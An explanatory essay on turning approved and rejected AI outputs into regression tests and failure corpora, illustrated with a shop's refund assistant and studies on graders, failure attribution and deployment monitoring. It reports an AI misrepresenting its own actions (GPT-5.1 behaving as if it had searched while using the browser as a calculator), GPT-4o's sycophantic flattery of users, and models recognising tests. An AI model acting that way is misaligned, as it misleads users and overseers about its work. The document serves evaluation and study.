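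METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests. These covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid change in only one of them. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit because OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted rejected changes that a maintainer would have accepted. A change that fails a badly designed test may still be wrong. METR also didn't choose the 31 changes at random, so the one in 27 is a weak estimate.

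For the shop, over-specification does the most harm when it compares two versions of the assistant. The earlier formula for the approval rate also works for a grader, with *c* and *m* now standing for the shares of correct and wrong drafts that it passes:

pass rate = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*m*

Suppose 90% of the current version's drafts are correct, and the grader passes 98% of those and 10% of the wrong ones. The pass rate is 89.2%. A new version gets 95% right but words its replies differently, so the grader passes only 88% of its correct drafts. Its pass rate is 84.1%, and the shop would reject the better version. The developer wrote the tests around the old version's replies, which gives that version an advantage unrelated to quality. Trying differently worded good replies in step six is the easiest way to guard against this.

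### The CORE-Bench correction

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers found that the grader penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After the grading was corrected and the model was run with less restrictive software around it, it scored 95%.

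Bad grading explains only part of the increase. The benchmark maintainers' page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.22% with the original software, and their page *Claude Code* lists 77.78% for the same model with Anthropic's coding agent. If the 77.78% figure predates the corrected grading, the change of software accounts for about 36 of the 53 points and the grading for about 17. The maintainers write in *CORE-Bench Hard* that the new software drastically outperformed the old, "especially after fixing a few grading errors".

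If an approved reply says "$34", the grader should also accept "$34.00", and the developer has to choose such tolerances deliberately. The software in the test should also match the software in deployment, because otherwise a low score may reflect limits that real users never encounter.

### Model graders and the reference answer

A model grader can compare a draft with the approved reply by meaning, which avoids many of the problems with word overlap. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* says that strong model graders agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. But a grader that agrees with people on most answers may still depart from the reference it is given.

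In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 models and four sets of factual questions. They replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one and told each model to grade against the reference. For each question, they wrote one answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. A grader that followed its instructions would reverse its verdicts when the reference changed.

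Many graders did not follow the replacement references. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers should have been marked correct and half incorrect, so random guessing would have done as well. Llama 3.3 70B fell to 36.2%. The most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the reference. When the researchers instead used replacements that the grader would have judged correct, the drop almost disappeared, so the models evidently understood the task but gave too much weight to what they had learned in training.

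Newer models with more reasoning lost less accuracy. GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on every question set. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B scored 85.2% on the altered science questions, against 49.3% for the ordinary version. Prompting a model to reason was less reliable. It widened GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points, although it helped when the wrong references were plausible. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop to 34.1 points.

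The experiment used short factual questions and deliberately false references, so it can't show how often a grader would misjudge refund replies. The models overrode the reference less often when the information was of a kind that changes quickly, so the shop's policies may cause fewer errors than scientific facts. But a model was probably trained on many return policies that require customers to send goods back, so it might mark down a reply that lets someone keep a kettle. The check in step six should reveal this, because the approved reply would fail against its own reference. Giving the grader the exact policy rule and using code to check amounts and dates should also help.

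### Whether approved outputs hold a system to its past level

One objection to using approved outputs as tests is that they preserve the standard of the system that produced them. If a new version writes a better reply, such as one that also says when the money will arrive, a strict reference test may count the improvement as an error.

Part of the objection describes what a regression suite is for. The objection also leaves out outputs that staff edited before approving. If staff had to rewrite half of a draft before sending it, the final reply is better than what the assistant could produce, so the case can serve as a capability test. The main problem arises when a reference is treated as the best possible answer, and developers have a few ways to avoid this.

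Property checks test only whether an output meets minimum requirements. If a reply must give the right amount and let the customer keep the kettle, one that also gives a payment date rightly passes, but it scores no higher than one without the date. A suite made only of property checks will show that a new version is no worse on the properties it checks, but it will miss most of what makes the version better.

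Pairwise comparison can detect the improvement. The grader compares the approved reply with the new draft and picks the better one or calls a tie. OpenAI's guide recommends this method because models are better at choosing between options than at open-ended judgement. It also warns that models can favour an answer because of its position or length. Running each comparison in both orders, and counting a tie if the verdict changes, corrects for position bias. Length bias is harder to correct because the payment date makes the reply both longer and better.

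Suppose the shop compares 200 pairs, and the new draft wins 70, loses 40 and ties 90. It wins 64% of the 110 comparisons that have a winner. If the versions were equally good, that figure would be 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25/110), or about 4.8 percentage points. The result is nearly three standard errors above 50%, so it is unlikely to be chance, provided that the cases are independent and the grader isn't just rewarding length. The amount needs a separate check, because a well-written reply that promises the wrong amount, such as $43, could win a comparison.

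The shop can also revise the references. When a reviewer prefers a new draft to the approved one, the new draft becomes the reference, and the developer keeps the old version with its date. A person should decide each replacement. If a model grader that favors long replies made the choice, the references would grow longer with every release, and the test results would still show steady progress.

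Another way is to store instructions for working out the answer. Microsoft's *Ground Truth Curation Process for AI Systems* (2025) describes a project for a business customer in which engineers collected questions from the customer's experts and wrote a database query to answer each one. They ran each query on typical cases, extreme cases and cases that should return no records. The experts checked the results in a spreadsheet. When they found a mistake, the engineers corrected the query and ran it again. Microsoft reports no measurements of how well this worked. For the kettle, the reference would be "the price paid for the damaged item" instead of "$34", so the same test could run on any damaged item under $50. References still go out of date when the policy changes, and a query based on a misreading of the policy will produce wrong answers for every order it covers.

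## Turning rejected outputs and their diagnoses into a failure corpus

A failure corpus is a collection of rejected outputs, each stored with its trace and a diagnosis that records what went wrong, where it began and why. Some rejections are mistaken and don't belong in it. With the error rates used earlier, the shop's more careful staff would reject 780 drafts a month, including 180 correct ones. Someone therefore has to confirm that a draft was wrong before looking for the cause.

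### The parts of a diagnosis

A useful diagnosis has six parts, shown here for the coat draft.

| Part | Coat draft |
|---|---|
| Visible symptom | Promises $120 in cash 41 days after delivery |
| First wrong step | The policy search, which returned the holiday policy |
| Cause | The policy expired on 31 January but stayed in the library, and the search ignores expiry dates |
| Expected behaviour | Explain the 30-day limit and offer store credit |
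| Severity | $120 lost if the reply goes out, and the same fault affects other late requests |
| Evidence in the trace | The search result, with the policy's end date, and the order lookup showing delivery on 3 March |

The first wrong step can come well before the symptom. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a group of AI agents that had to count the films appearing in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a correct ranking at step 12. Another misread it at step 16 and left out *Demon Slayer*, so the answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. A developer who looked only at step 19 might suspect a counting error.

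*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would turn a failed run into a successful one. The correction replaces the action at one step with a correct one, keeps the earlier steps, and lets the later steps follow from the change. When several steps qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

Sometimes no single action ruins the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) applied a stricter standard to simulated airline and retail customer service, looking for the first database change that made the correct final state unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such a change, including nearly 40% of the airline failures and about 2% of the retail failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have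 finished the task. A diagnosis of such a failure should record what the agent left undone and where it stopped.

When a request is ambiguous, the expected behaviour may be to ask what the user wants, or to choose a method that the user can undo, rather than to produce the right answer. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes such a case. A user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the macro deleted entire rows. ChatGPT couldn't have known which deletion the user wanted.

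A failure's severity should reflect the harm it would have caused if nobody had caught it. A clumsy apology and a promise of $120 are both rejections in the log, but the promise should be tested sooner. Anthropic likewise advises teams to prioritize the failures that affect users most.

### One symptom with several causes

A diagnosis needs to name the fault, not just record "wrong answer", because different faults can produce the same wrong reply. The coat draft, for example, could have promised the same $120 for any of the reasons below.

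| Cause | What the trace would show | Repair | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing policy document | The search finds no rule for unworn clothes, and the draft offers a refund anyway | Restore the document | Run the search live and check that it returns the 30-day rule. In a second case, remove the rule and check that the assistant refers the request to staff |
| Wrong tool argument | The assistant looks up another coat the customer bought, delivered on 3 April | Change how the assistant identifies the order | Give a customer two coat orders and check which order number the assistant looks up |
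| Ambiguous rule | The policy allows 30 days for clothing and 60 for "seasonal goods", without saying which a winter coat is | Have the shop decide and rewrite the rule | None until the shop decides, then one case on each side of the line |

A single test that forbids a cash refund would catch the symptom in all of these cases, but it could also pass when the assistant looks up the wrong order. If that order were from last year, the assistant would correctly refuse to refund it, and the test would miss the lookup error. The developer should be most careful with the ambiguous rule, because writing a test before the shop has decided what the rule means would make the developer's guess the standard for every later version.

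### Error analysis

Error analysis is a way to find out which separately diagnosed failures are related. The developer writes open-ended notes on individual traces, groups the notes into failure modes (kinds of error that can recur across inputs), counts the cases in each group, and revises the groups when they don't fit.

*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment-rental industry, catalogued its assistant's failures with Husain's help. The team built a simple viewer that showed each conversation beside a space for notes, and described any undesired behaviour in their own words instead of choosing from a list. A language model then drafted a taxonomy of failure modes from the notes. The team assigned a failure mode to each conversation and counted how often each mode occurred in a spreadsheet.

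Three issues accounted for over 60% of the problems. The assistant handled the flow of conversation badly, for example by missing context. It didn't recognise when to pass a conversation to a person, and it struggled to reschedule appointments. It was particularly weak on dates, failing 66% of the time on requests such as "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now". The team sorted the date failures into types and wrote tests for them, and Husain reports that the success rate rose from 33% to 95%.

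Husain is a consultant describing his own project, and he says only that the team annotated "dozens" of conversations, so the percentages are rough. The 60% is a share of the problems found and doesn't measure how often those problems occur across all use. But the team mainly needed to decide what to fix first, and rough counts are good enough for that.

OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) recommends much the same procedure, starting with about 50 failing traces. It credits a course by Shankar and Husain, so it isn't independent support for the method. A random sample of 50 should include the common failure modes. A mode that accounts for 5% of failures has a 92% chance of appearing at least once, while one that accounts for 1% has only about a 40% chance. Rare but serious failures need to be collected in other ways, such as from complaints or deliberate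 searches.

The developer must also choose whether to group failures by symptom or by cause. In OpenAI's example, a broken link to a floor plan and a list of amenities crammed into one block of text both count as formatting errors. They may look similar to a user, but the link could be broken because the web page is missing, which no formatting instruction would fix.

Suppose the shop's developer reads 50 rejected drafts and confirms 39 failures. Grouped by symptom, they are 16 refunds promised after the deadline, nine wrong amounts, eight unnecessary returns and six others. The developer then finds from the traces that expired policies caused nine of the late refund promises, three of the wrong amounts and six of the unnecessary returns. Expired policies caused 18 of the 39 failures in total, but the grouping by symptom didn't show this. The corpus should label each failure with both its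 symptom, which reviewers see, and its cause, which developers have to repair.

Ready-made taxonomies can suggest what to look for. Huo and colleagues describe one called MAST, which lists 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 traces of multi-agent systems. It gives considerable weight to coordination breakdowns between agents, which can't occur in the shop's single assistant. Husain argues that people who start from general categories often miss problems specific to their product. An expired holiday policy is one such problem, because a general label such as "incorrect information" would give no one a reason to check the library's dates.

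### From one failure to a set of tests

Before writing a test, the developer should reproduce the failure by running the same input repeatedly from the same starting state. If the assistant makes the mistake in one run out of ten, five runs will show no mistake 59% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake again.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) found that many failures don't recur reliably. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents built on small models paid refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. The agents produced 124 clean failures, and in 78 of these the agent failed again in at least one of two further attempts. Canale and Soulis then restarted each of the 78 runs five times from just before its first irreversible action, and kept the 62 in which the agent recovered at most once.

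They discarded the others because they needed stable failures for a benchmark. The shop should keep its intermittent failures, since an assistant that wrongly promises money in one run out of ten will make the same promise to real customers. Each of these failures needs a test that runs many times and has a required pass rate.

Next, the developer reduces the input to the smallest version that still fails. If the assistant still promises a refund without the sentence "I haven't worn it", that sentence can go. The customer's other orders can go too if removing them changes nothing. The reduced case might contain only a request for money back, an order more than 30 days old and the policy library. The parts that the developer can't remove are clues to the cause.

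Reducing a case too far can remove the conditions that cause the failure. The search may return the expired policy only when hundreds of other documents compete with it, so the fault would not appear in a library of two documents. The developer should rerun the case several times after each cut and keep the original record for comparison.

It also helps if each case contains only one mistake. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, collected failed runs of programming agents and kept only those that failed exactly one test, because multiple failed tests could reflect separate errors. That rule cut their collection from 364 runs to 102. Instead of discarding a draft with a wrong deadline and a wrong amount, the shop can split it into two cases.

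A fix can pass the reduced case without solving the problem. If the developer adds "never refund coats after 30 days" to the prompt, the coat test will pass, but the assistant will still refund boots after 30 days. To catch this, the developer can write variants that change the product, price, delivery date and wording but keep the same fault. Four products, three delivery dates and two wordings give 24 variants. The developer should set some aside until the fix is finished, so that nobody can tailor the fix to them.

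A language model can help write the variants, but OpenAI warns that just asking for a number of examples tends to produce similar ones. Its guide suggests listing the dimensions that matter, such as the channel, the purpose and the kind of customer, and requesting a message for each combination. Adding irrelevant details, mistakes or slang makes the messages harder to handle. Husain recommends generating only the users' messages, not the expected replies, and checking that each message creates the intended situation. His sample code for a property search stops if a query meant to find no listings finds one. A similar check on the coat variants would confirm that each order is past the 30-day limit but within the 60 days the expired policy allowed.

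The set also needs cases where the rejected behaviour would be right. Anthropic's web-search tests, described earlier, included both kinds of case. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests, and Anthropic keeps adding examples as new problems appear.

For the shop, the opposite case could be a customer who receives a coat on 1 December and asks for a refund on 15 January. That is 45 days after delivery, but the holiday policy is still in force, so the assistant should promise the refund. A fix that tells the assistant to refuse every refund after 30 days would pass all 24 variants but fail this case.

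### How well models diagnose failures

Diagnosis by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. At that pace, the shop's 600 genuine failures a month would take about 275 hours to diagnose, although its traces are much shorter.

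When the researchers gave the same logs to language models, the best results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Later methods have done much better. Deng and colleagues' system maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows suspected errors through the run. It found the exact step in up to 52.7% of the Who&When failures. The same models found it in only 15% to 18% when they read the whole log at once, so how a system organises the search matters a lot.

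Higher scores on some benchmarks may partly reflect how researchers made the failures. Deng and colleagues' system located up to 80.3% of the errors in a sample from Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built Who&When Pro by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one subset the agent wrote down no reasoning after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time.

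Naagarajan and Streif found a similar shortcut. A rule that always chose the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in the data they tested, but it did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay. A developer should therefore check how far a diagnosis tool beats this rule before trusting its accuracy.

Finding the step is also easier than explaining the error. On the Who&When Pro sample, the system that located 80.3% of the errors assigned only 41.0% to the right failure mode. Wang and colleagues tested explanations directly on their 102 programming failures, which averaged about 52 steps. Their tool, TrajAudit, makes a first guess from the failed test and hides tool output that seems irrelevant, though the model can reopen it. Without access to a correct solution, it identified the exact step in 52.0% of cases and came within three steps in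 65.7%. The best earlier method identified the exact step in 30.4%.

TrajAudit's explanation matched the human one in 52.9% of cases, according to a model grader that agreed with people 93.3% of the time. With a different model, the tool found more of the wrong steps (55.9%) but explained fewer of the errors (45.9%). The researchers had removed ambiguous tasks and runs with several failed tests, so ordinary failures may be harder to diagnose. The shop's traces contain only two tool calls and a draft, which makes the wrong step fairly easy to find. The cause will take more work to find, and a person needs to check the tool's explanations because they are right only about half the time.

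All of these systems start with a run that someone knows has failed. Sheahan, at OpenAI, instead looked for failures that might not have been reported, using reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened. The search covered only users whose settings allowed it. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted the evidence, and grouped the problems by theme.

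Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. This helps reviewers decide what to read first, but it is weak evidence about any one conversation. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, only about 2% of those with a worsening mood would. In one example, the user wanted help with increasingly desperate messages asking someone for a gift card. The model flagged the conversation because it misclassified the distress in those messages as the user's own. The flag did uncover a possible scam, but Sheahan calls the catch fortunate.

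Sheahan also tested the models on conversations that experts had labelled. GPT-5 was best at detecting problems and rating their severity, followed by the older o3 and then o1. The test set contained a higher share of problems than ordinary traffic, so its scores don't show how many alarms would be correct in real use. The shop could use the same approach to pick approved drafts for a second look, starting with those that drew an annoyed reply.

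*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) automates error analysis across a whole collection of traces. Some models propose patterns from a sample, and others test each pattern against every trace, so each finding comes with a count and a list of cases. In one example, an agent used Python to answer difficult academic questions. In 94 of its 112 wrong answers, the code ran without an error message but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

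To test whether such reports are useful, the researchers gave professional developers 90 minutes to improve the software around a spreadsheet agent. The original agent passed 27.0% of the test tasks. Six developers who had a report from a simpler system raised this to 43.2% on average, and six who had an Insights Generator report raised it to 57.4%. Everyone in a group received the same report. No group worked without one, so the study can't show how much the developers would have improved the agent unaided.

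A separate experiment suggests that developers might have achieved a lot without the reports. A coding agent with no report and no traces raised the pass rate on spreadsheet tasks from 41–44% to 78%. With Insights Generator reports, it reached 84%. The reports also did little for developers working on an agent for longer professional tasks. Their agent scored 20.5%, compared with 18.4% when they used the simpler system's report and 19.4% for the unmodified agent.

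### Whether a diagnosis is more than a story

One objection to failure corpora is that diagnoses are written in hindsight and may be plausible but wrong. The person or model writing one knows how the run ended and can nearly always find an earlier step to blame.

Manglik and colleagues provide some evidence that plausibility is a poor guide. Twelve experts rated the findings in two spreadsheet reports, one from each system, without knowing which system produced which. The average ratings were 4.25 and 4.22 out of five, and agreement among the experts was only 0.10, where 1 is perfect. But developers who worked from the two systems' reports got quite different results.

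A better test of a diagnosis is whether repairing the named cause removes the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies this to single steps. It replaces a step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement turns failure into success. But agents vary from run to run, so a rerun can succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis correct for this with a control, in which the agent continues from the same point after repeating its original action:

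effect of the repair = success rate with the repair − success rate with the original action

As a control, the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the original action. The agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time with no diagnosis. Without the control, a random guess would have earned credit for those recoveries. Repairs proposed by the 13 models they tested raised the success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points over the control. The differences between models were too uncertain to rank them, and five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model.

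In one case, a reasonable-looking repair made an agent less successful. The agent had paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries, and its only mistake was an incomplete email. Nine models corrected the email, after which the agent succeeded in at least four of five runs, compared with one of five in the control. Another model changed the amount of a refund, and the agent then failed all five runs, though it succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original action.

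Agreement between models can't replace this test. Canale and Soulis ranked GPT-6 Astra eighth by the effect of its repairs, though the ranking is uncertain. It would have come first if they had scored each model by how often it chose the step that the others favoured.

Wang and colleagues also checked some of their human diagnoses by correcting the step that the annotators had blamed in 30 randomly chosen runs. The agent then completed the task in all 30. This is good evidence that the annotators had found places where a correction helps, but a control would make it stronger, since some of the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

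The shop's developer can test the coat diagnosis by running the case 20 times with the expired policy in place and 20 times with it removed, changing nothing else. If the assistant passes three runs with the policy and 19 without it, removing the policy raised the pass rate by 80 percentage points. If it passes 12 instead of three with the policy in place, the effect is only 35 points, and something else probably contributes to the failure.

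A successful repair still doesn't prove that the diagnosis identified the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy would fix the outcome, and so would correcting the refund. Likewise, a prompt that forbids refunds after 30 days would fix the coat reply but leave the expired policy in the library.

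The variants and the opposite case help distinguish these explanations. If expired policies are the cause, removing them should also fix the unnecessary returns and wrong amounts that the developer traced to them, and the January customer should still get a refund. The 30-day instruction would do neither. The developer should write down these predictions before trying the repair, to avoid changing the diagnosis to fit the result. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) takes a similar precaution by labelling each failure before looking at the repair outcomes. It found that the type of failure gives only partial information about which repairs will help.

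If the repair has no effect, the developer should mark the cause as unconfirmed and keep the case. The original test may still be sound, because it checks the reply against the shop's policy and doesn't depend on the diagnosis. The developer should review the variants, however, because the choice of what to vary assumed that the diagnosis was right.

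## Why use reveals failures that testing before release misses

A failure corpus takes a lot of work to build. The work pays off only if the corpus holds failures that testing before release would have missed. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Some failures are so rare that they appear only after thousands of trials, and a deployed system goes through far more trials than a test suite.
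2. Users do things that testers did not imagine.
3. Some failures need a long session, live data or a connection to other systems.
4. Some failures appear only with a new version.

If these are true, real use will produce failures that no earlier test produced. They don't guarantee that anyone will notice.

### Rare failures and the number of trials

Suppose the shop's assistant makes a particular mistake in one draft out of 5,000. The pass@k formula, applied to failures instead of passes, gives the mistake a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 500 tests and an 86% chance in a month of 10,000 drafts. Staff also have to catch it. If they catch 60% of wrong drafts, as the shop's more careful staff do, the chance that someone notices the mistake that month is about 70%. If they catch 20%, as the less careful staff do, the chance is about 33%.

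Passing every test also doesn't prove that a system's failure rate is zero. Under the *rule of three*, a system that passes all of n independent tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This limit is the failure rate p at which a system would pass all n tests only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 500 clean tests, the shop's failure rate could still be 0.6%, or 60 wrong drafts a month. Lowering the limit to one in 5,000 would take 15,000 clean tests. At the three cents a run that Bhardwaj paid in his experiments, those tests would cost only $450. Finding 15,000 realistic emails and grading the replies reliably would be harder than paying for the runs.

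These calculations assume that the tests resemble real drafts, but rarity is mainly a problem when testers don't know which cases to test. Suppose the mistake happens only when a customer paid partly by gift card and missed the deadline. One email in 500 fits that description, and the assistant gets one in ten of those wrong. The overall rate is still one in 5,000, but a tester who suspects this combination and tests it directly has a 95% chance of seeing the mistake within 29 runs.

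Language models can also fail on an input that they nearly always handle well. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

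Some of that increase could come from the automatic judge, because a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests through false alarms alone. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms at a similar rate can't explain most of the 74%. The requests were chosen for being harmful, so neither percentage applies to refund emails. The result does show that one run per test case can miss a failure even when the suite contains an input that can trigger it.

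### What testers don't think to try

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) argues that ordinary test suites cover too few uses. The suites also rely on prompts that someone wrote or selected for their difficulty, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

A small change in wording can make a model much more likely to answer a harmful request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. When one request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully. When the request instead asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimated chance was 19%. That was the highest of the 25 versions, but a deployed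 system receives far more than 25 wordings of a common request.

Testers can supplement the cases they imagine with years of refund emails from before the shop had an assistant, much as OpenAI replays past conversations with new models. The old emails won't cover new products, and customers may write differently once they suspect that a machine drafts the replies. But people have been asking shops for refunds for a long time, so I expect unforeseen uses to be a bigger problem for a general chatbot than for this assistant.

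### Sessions, live data and other systems

The coat failure depended on the date. The holiday policy was in force until 31 January, so an assistant that followed it would have passed a test in December but failed one in February.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists other failures that depend on the conditions in which a model is used. In a long conversation, the earliest instructions can drop out of the text the model receives, and the model continues without them and without any error message. An outside service can change its data format or reject requests when it receives too many. Vinay compiled 15 such failure modes from earlier research but did not measure how often they occur, so the list is useful for planning tests but can't show how many failures tests miss.

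A tester can reproduce most of these conditions by changing the date, writing a very long conversation or simulating a broken service, but there are too many combinations to test them all. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations, and a tester will probably try only a few. Deployment exposes the model to the combinations that occur in practice. Connecting a test to real systems would include more of them, but Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased model could then cause the damage the test was meant to prevent.

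### Failures that arrive with a new version

GPT-5.1 introduced a problem that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of answers generated before release would have revealed the problem. The behaviour was fairly common, so we can infer little from this about rarer ones, but it shows that some failures new to a version can be found without exposing users to them.

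An old corpus is also less useful for testing a new version of the assistant. The shop's records show what the current assistant gets wrong, and a new model may fix those mistakes and make others. Old cases can still show whether a repaired fault has returned, but only new tests or new use will reveal new faults.

Failures may change after a model update for reasons other than the update. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one deployment and the next. Changes in the models' standing instructions or in what users asked may explain some of this variation. The shop should therefore compare both versions on the same inputs before concluding that the new model caused the change.

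### Estimating the share of unseen failure modes

The shop can't list the failure modes it has never seen, but it can estimate how often they will turn up. Suppose the developer sorts a random sample of 200 failures into modes and finds that 30 modes occur exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen mode is:

f₁ / n = 30 / 200 = 15%

Here f₁ is the number of modes seen once and n is the number of failures in the sample. To see why this works, we can remove one failure at random and treat it as the next to arrive. Its mode is missing from the other 199 only if that mode occurred once in the original sample, which is true of 30 of the 200 failures.

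*STADS* (2018) applies this method to software testing, using statistics that ecologists developed to study undiscovered species. Dividing one by the estimate gives the number of further failures the shop's developer should expect to read before finding a new mode, which is about seven. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that when testing has found no errors, the tester can count kinds of program behaviour instead of kinds of failure. The estimate then gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test will expose an error.

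The estimate gives the share of failures that come from unseen modes, not the number of those modes or the harm they cause. If the shop's staff catch 600 genuine failures a month, about 90 would come from modes missing from the sample, but they could come from a few recurring modes or from 90 different ones. The estimate is also rough. If ten modes occurred exactly twice in the sample, the standard error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 22%.

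The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides failures into modes. If half of the 30 single cases belonged to modes already on the list, the estimate would fall to at most 7.5%. The method assumes that the next failure comes from the same source as the sample, so a sample of only the worst complaints would not work.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure that several kinds of test missed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

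Before release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and included high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Experts also spent time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their responses with everyone else's. The automated results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

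OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching usage and user feedback. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the behaviour was unacceptable. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. The number of trials doesn't explain why testing missed the behaviour, because it was common enough to become obvious within days, and the A/B test had already exposed real users to it.

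The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, a regression suite built only from answers that users liked could also have rewarded sycophancy.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts. That seems right. Wider use made the failure undeniable, but some people had noticed a sign of it before release.

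Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, even when A/B results looked good. It planned broader automated tests and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers. OpenAI published these plans a week after the release, too soon to know whether they would work.

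### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, identifies three changes that led users to complain that the company's coding agent was getting worse.

| Change | What testing found | Effect on users | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits | The agent seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
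| 26 March: removal of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | No problem in code reviews, automated tests or staff use | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | 10 April |
| 16 April: an instruction to keep replies short | No decline in the evaluations Anthropic ran | Worse coding | 20 April |

The idle-session bug appeared only under unusual conditions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. A change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour, but it deleted reasoning again on every later turn. To find the bug, a tester would have had to leave a session idle for an hour, continue it for several turns and check what the model could still see.

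Staff use didn't reveal the bug either. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce: one ran only inside Anthropic, and the other hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A test for the bug is easy to write now that someone knows what to check, so users helped mainly by revealing that the test was needed.

The other two changes support the coverage argument less well. Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning made the agent slightly worse. Anthropic decided that the shorter waits were worth it, but users disagreed. More test cases would not have corrected this mistake about what people wanted.

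Testing before release could have caught the problem with the instruction to keep replies short, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Small drops are easy to miss because the number of trials needed to detect a drop grows with the inverse square of its size. If the 3% means three percentage points, detecting it takes about 11 times as many trials as detecting a ten-point drop.

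The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic initially struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Willison (2026) observed that the complaints were based on real problems. Anthropic credits users who sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. A general complaint that quality had fallen would not have led anyone to idle sessions, which is a good reason to store the trace with each rejection.

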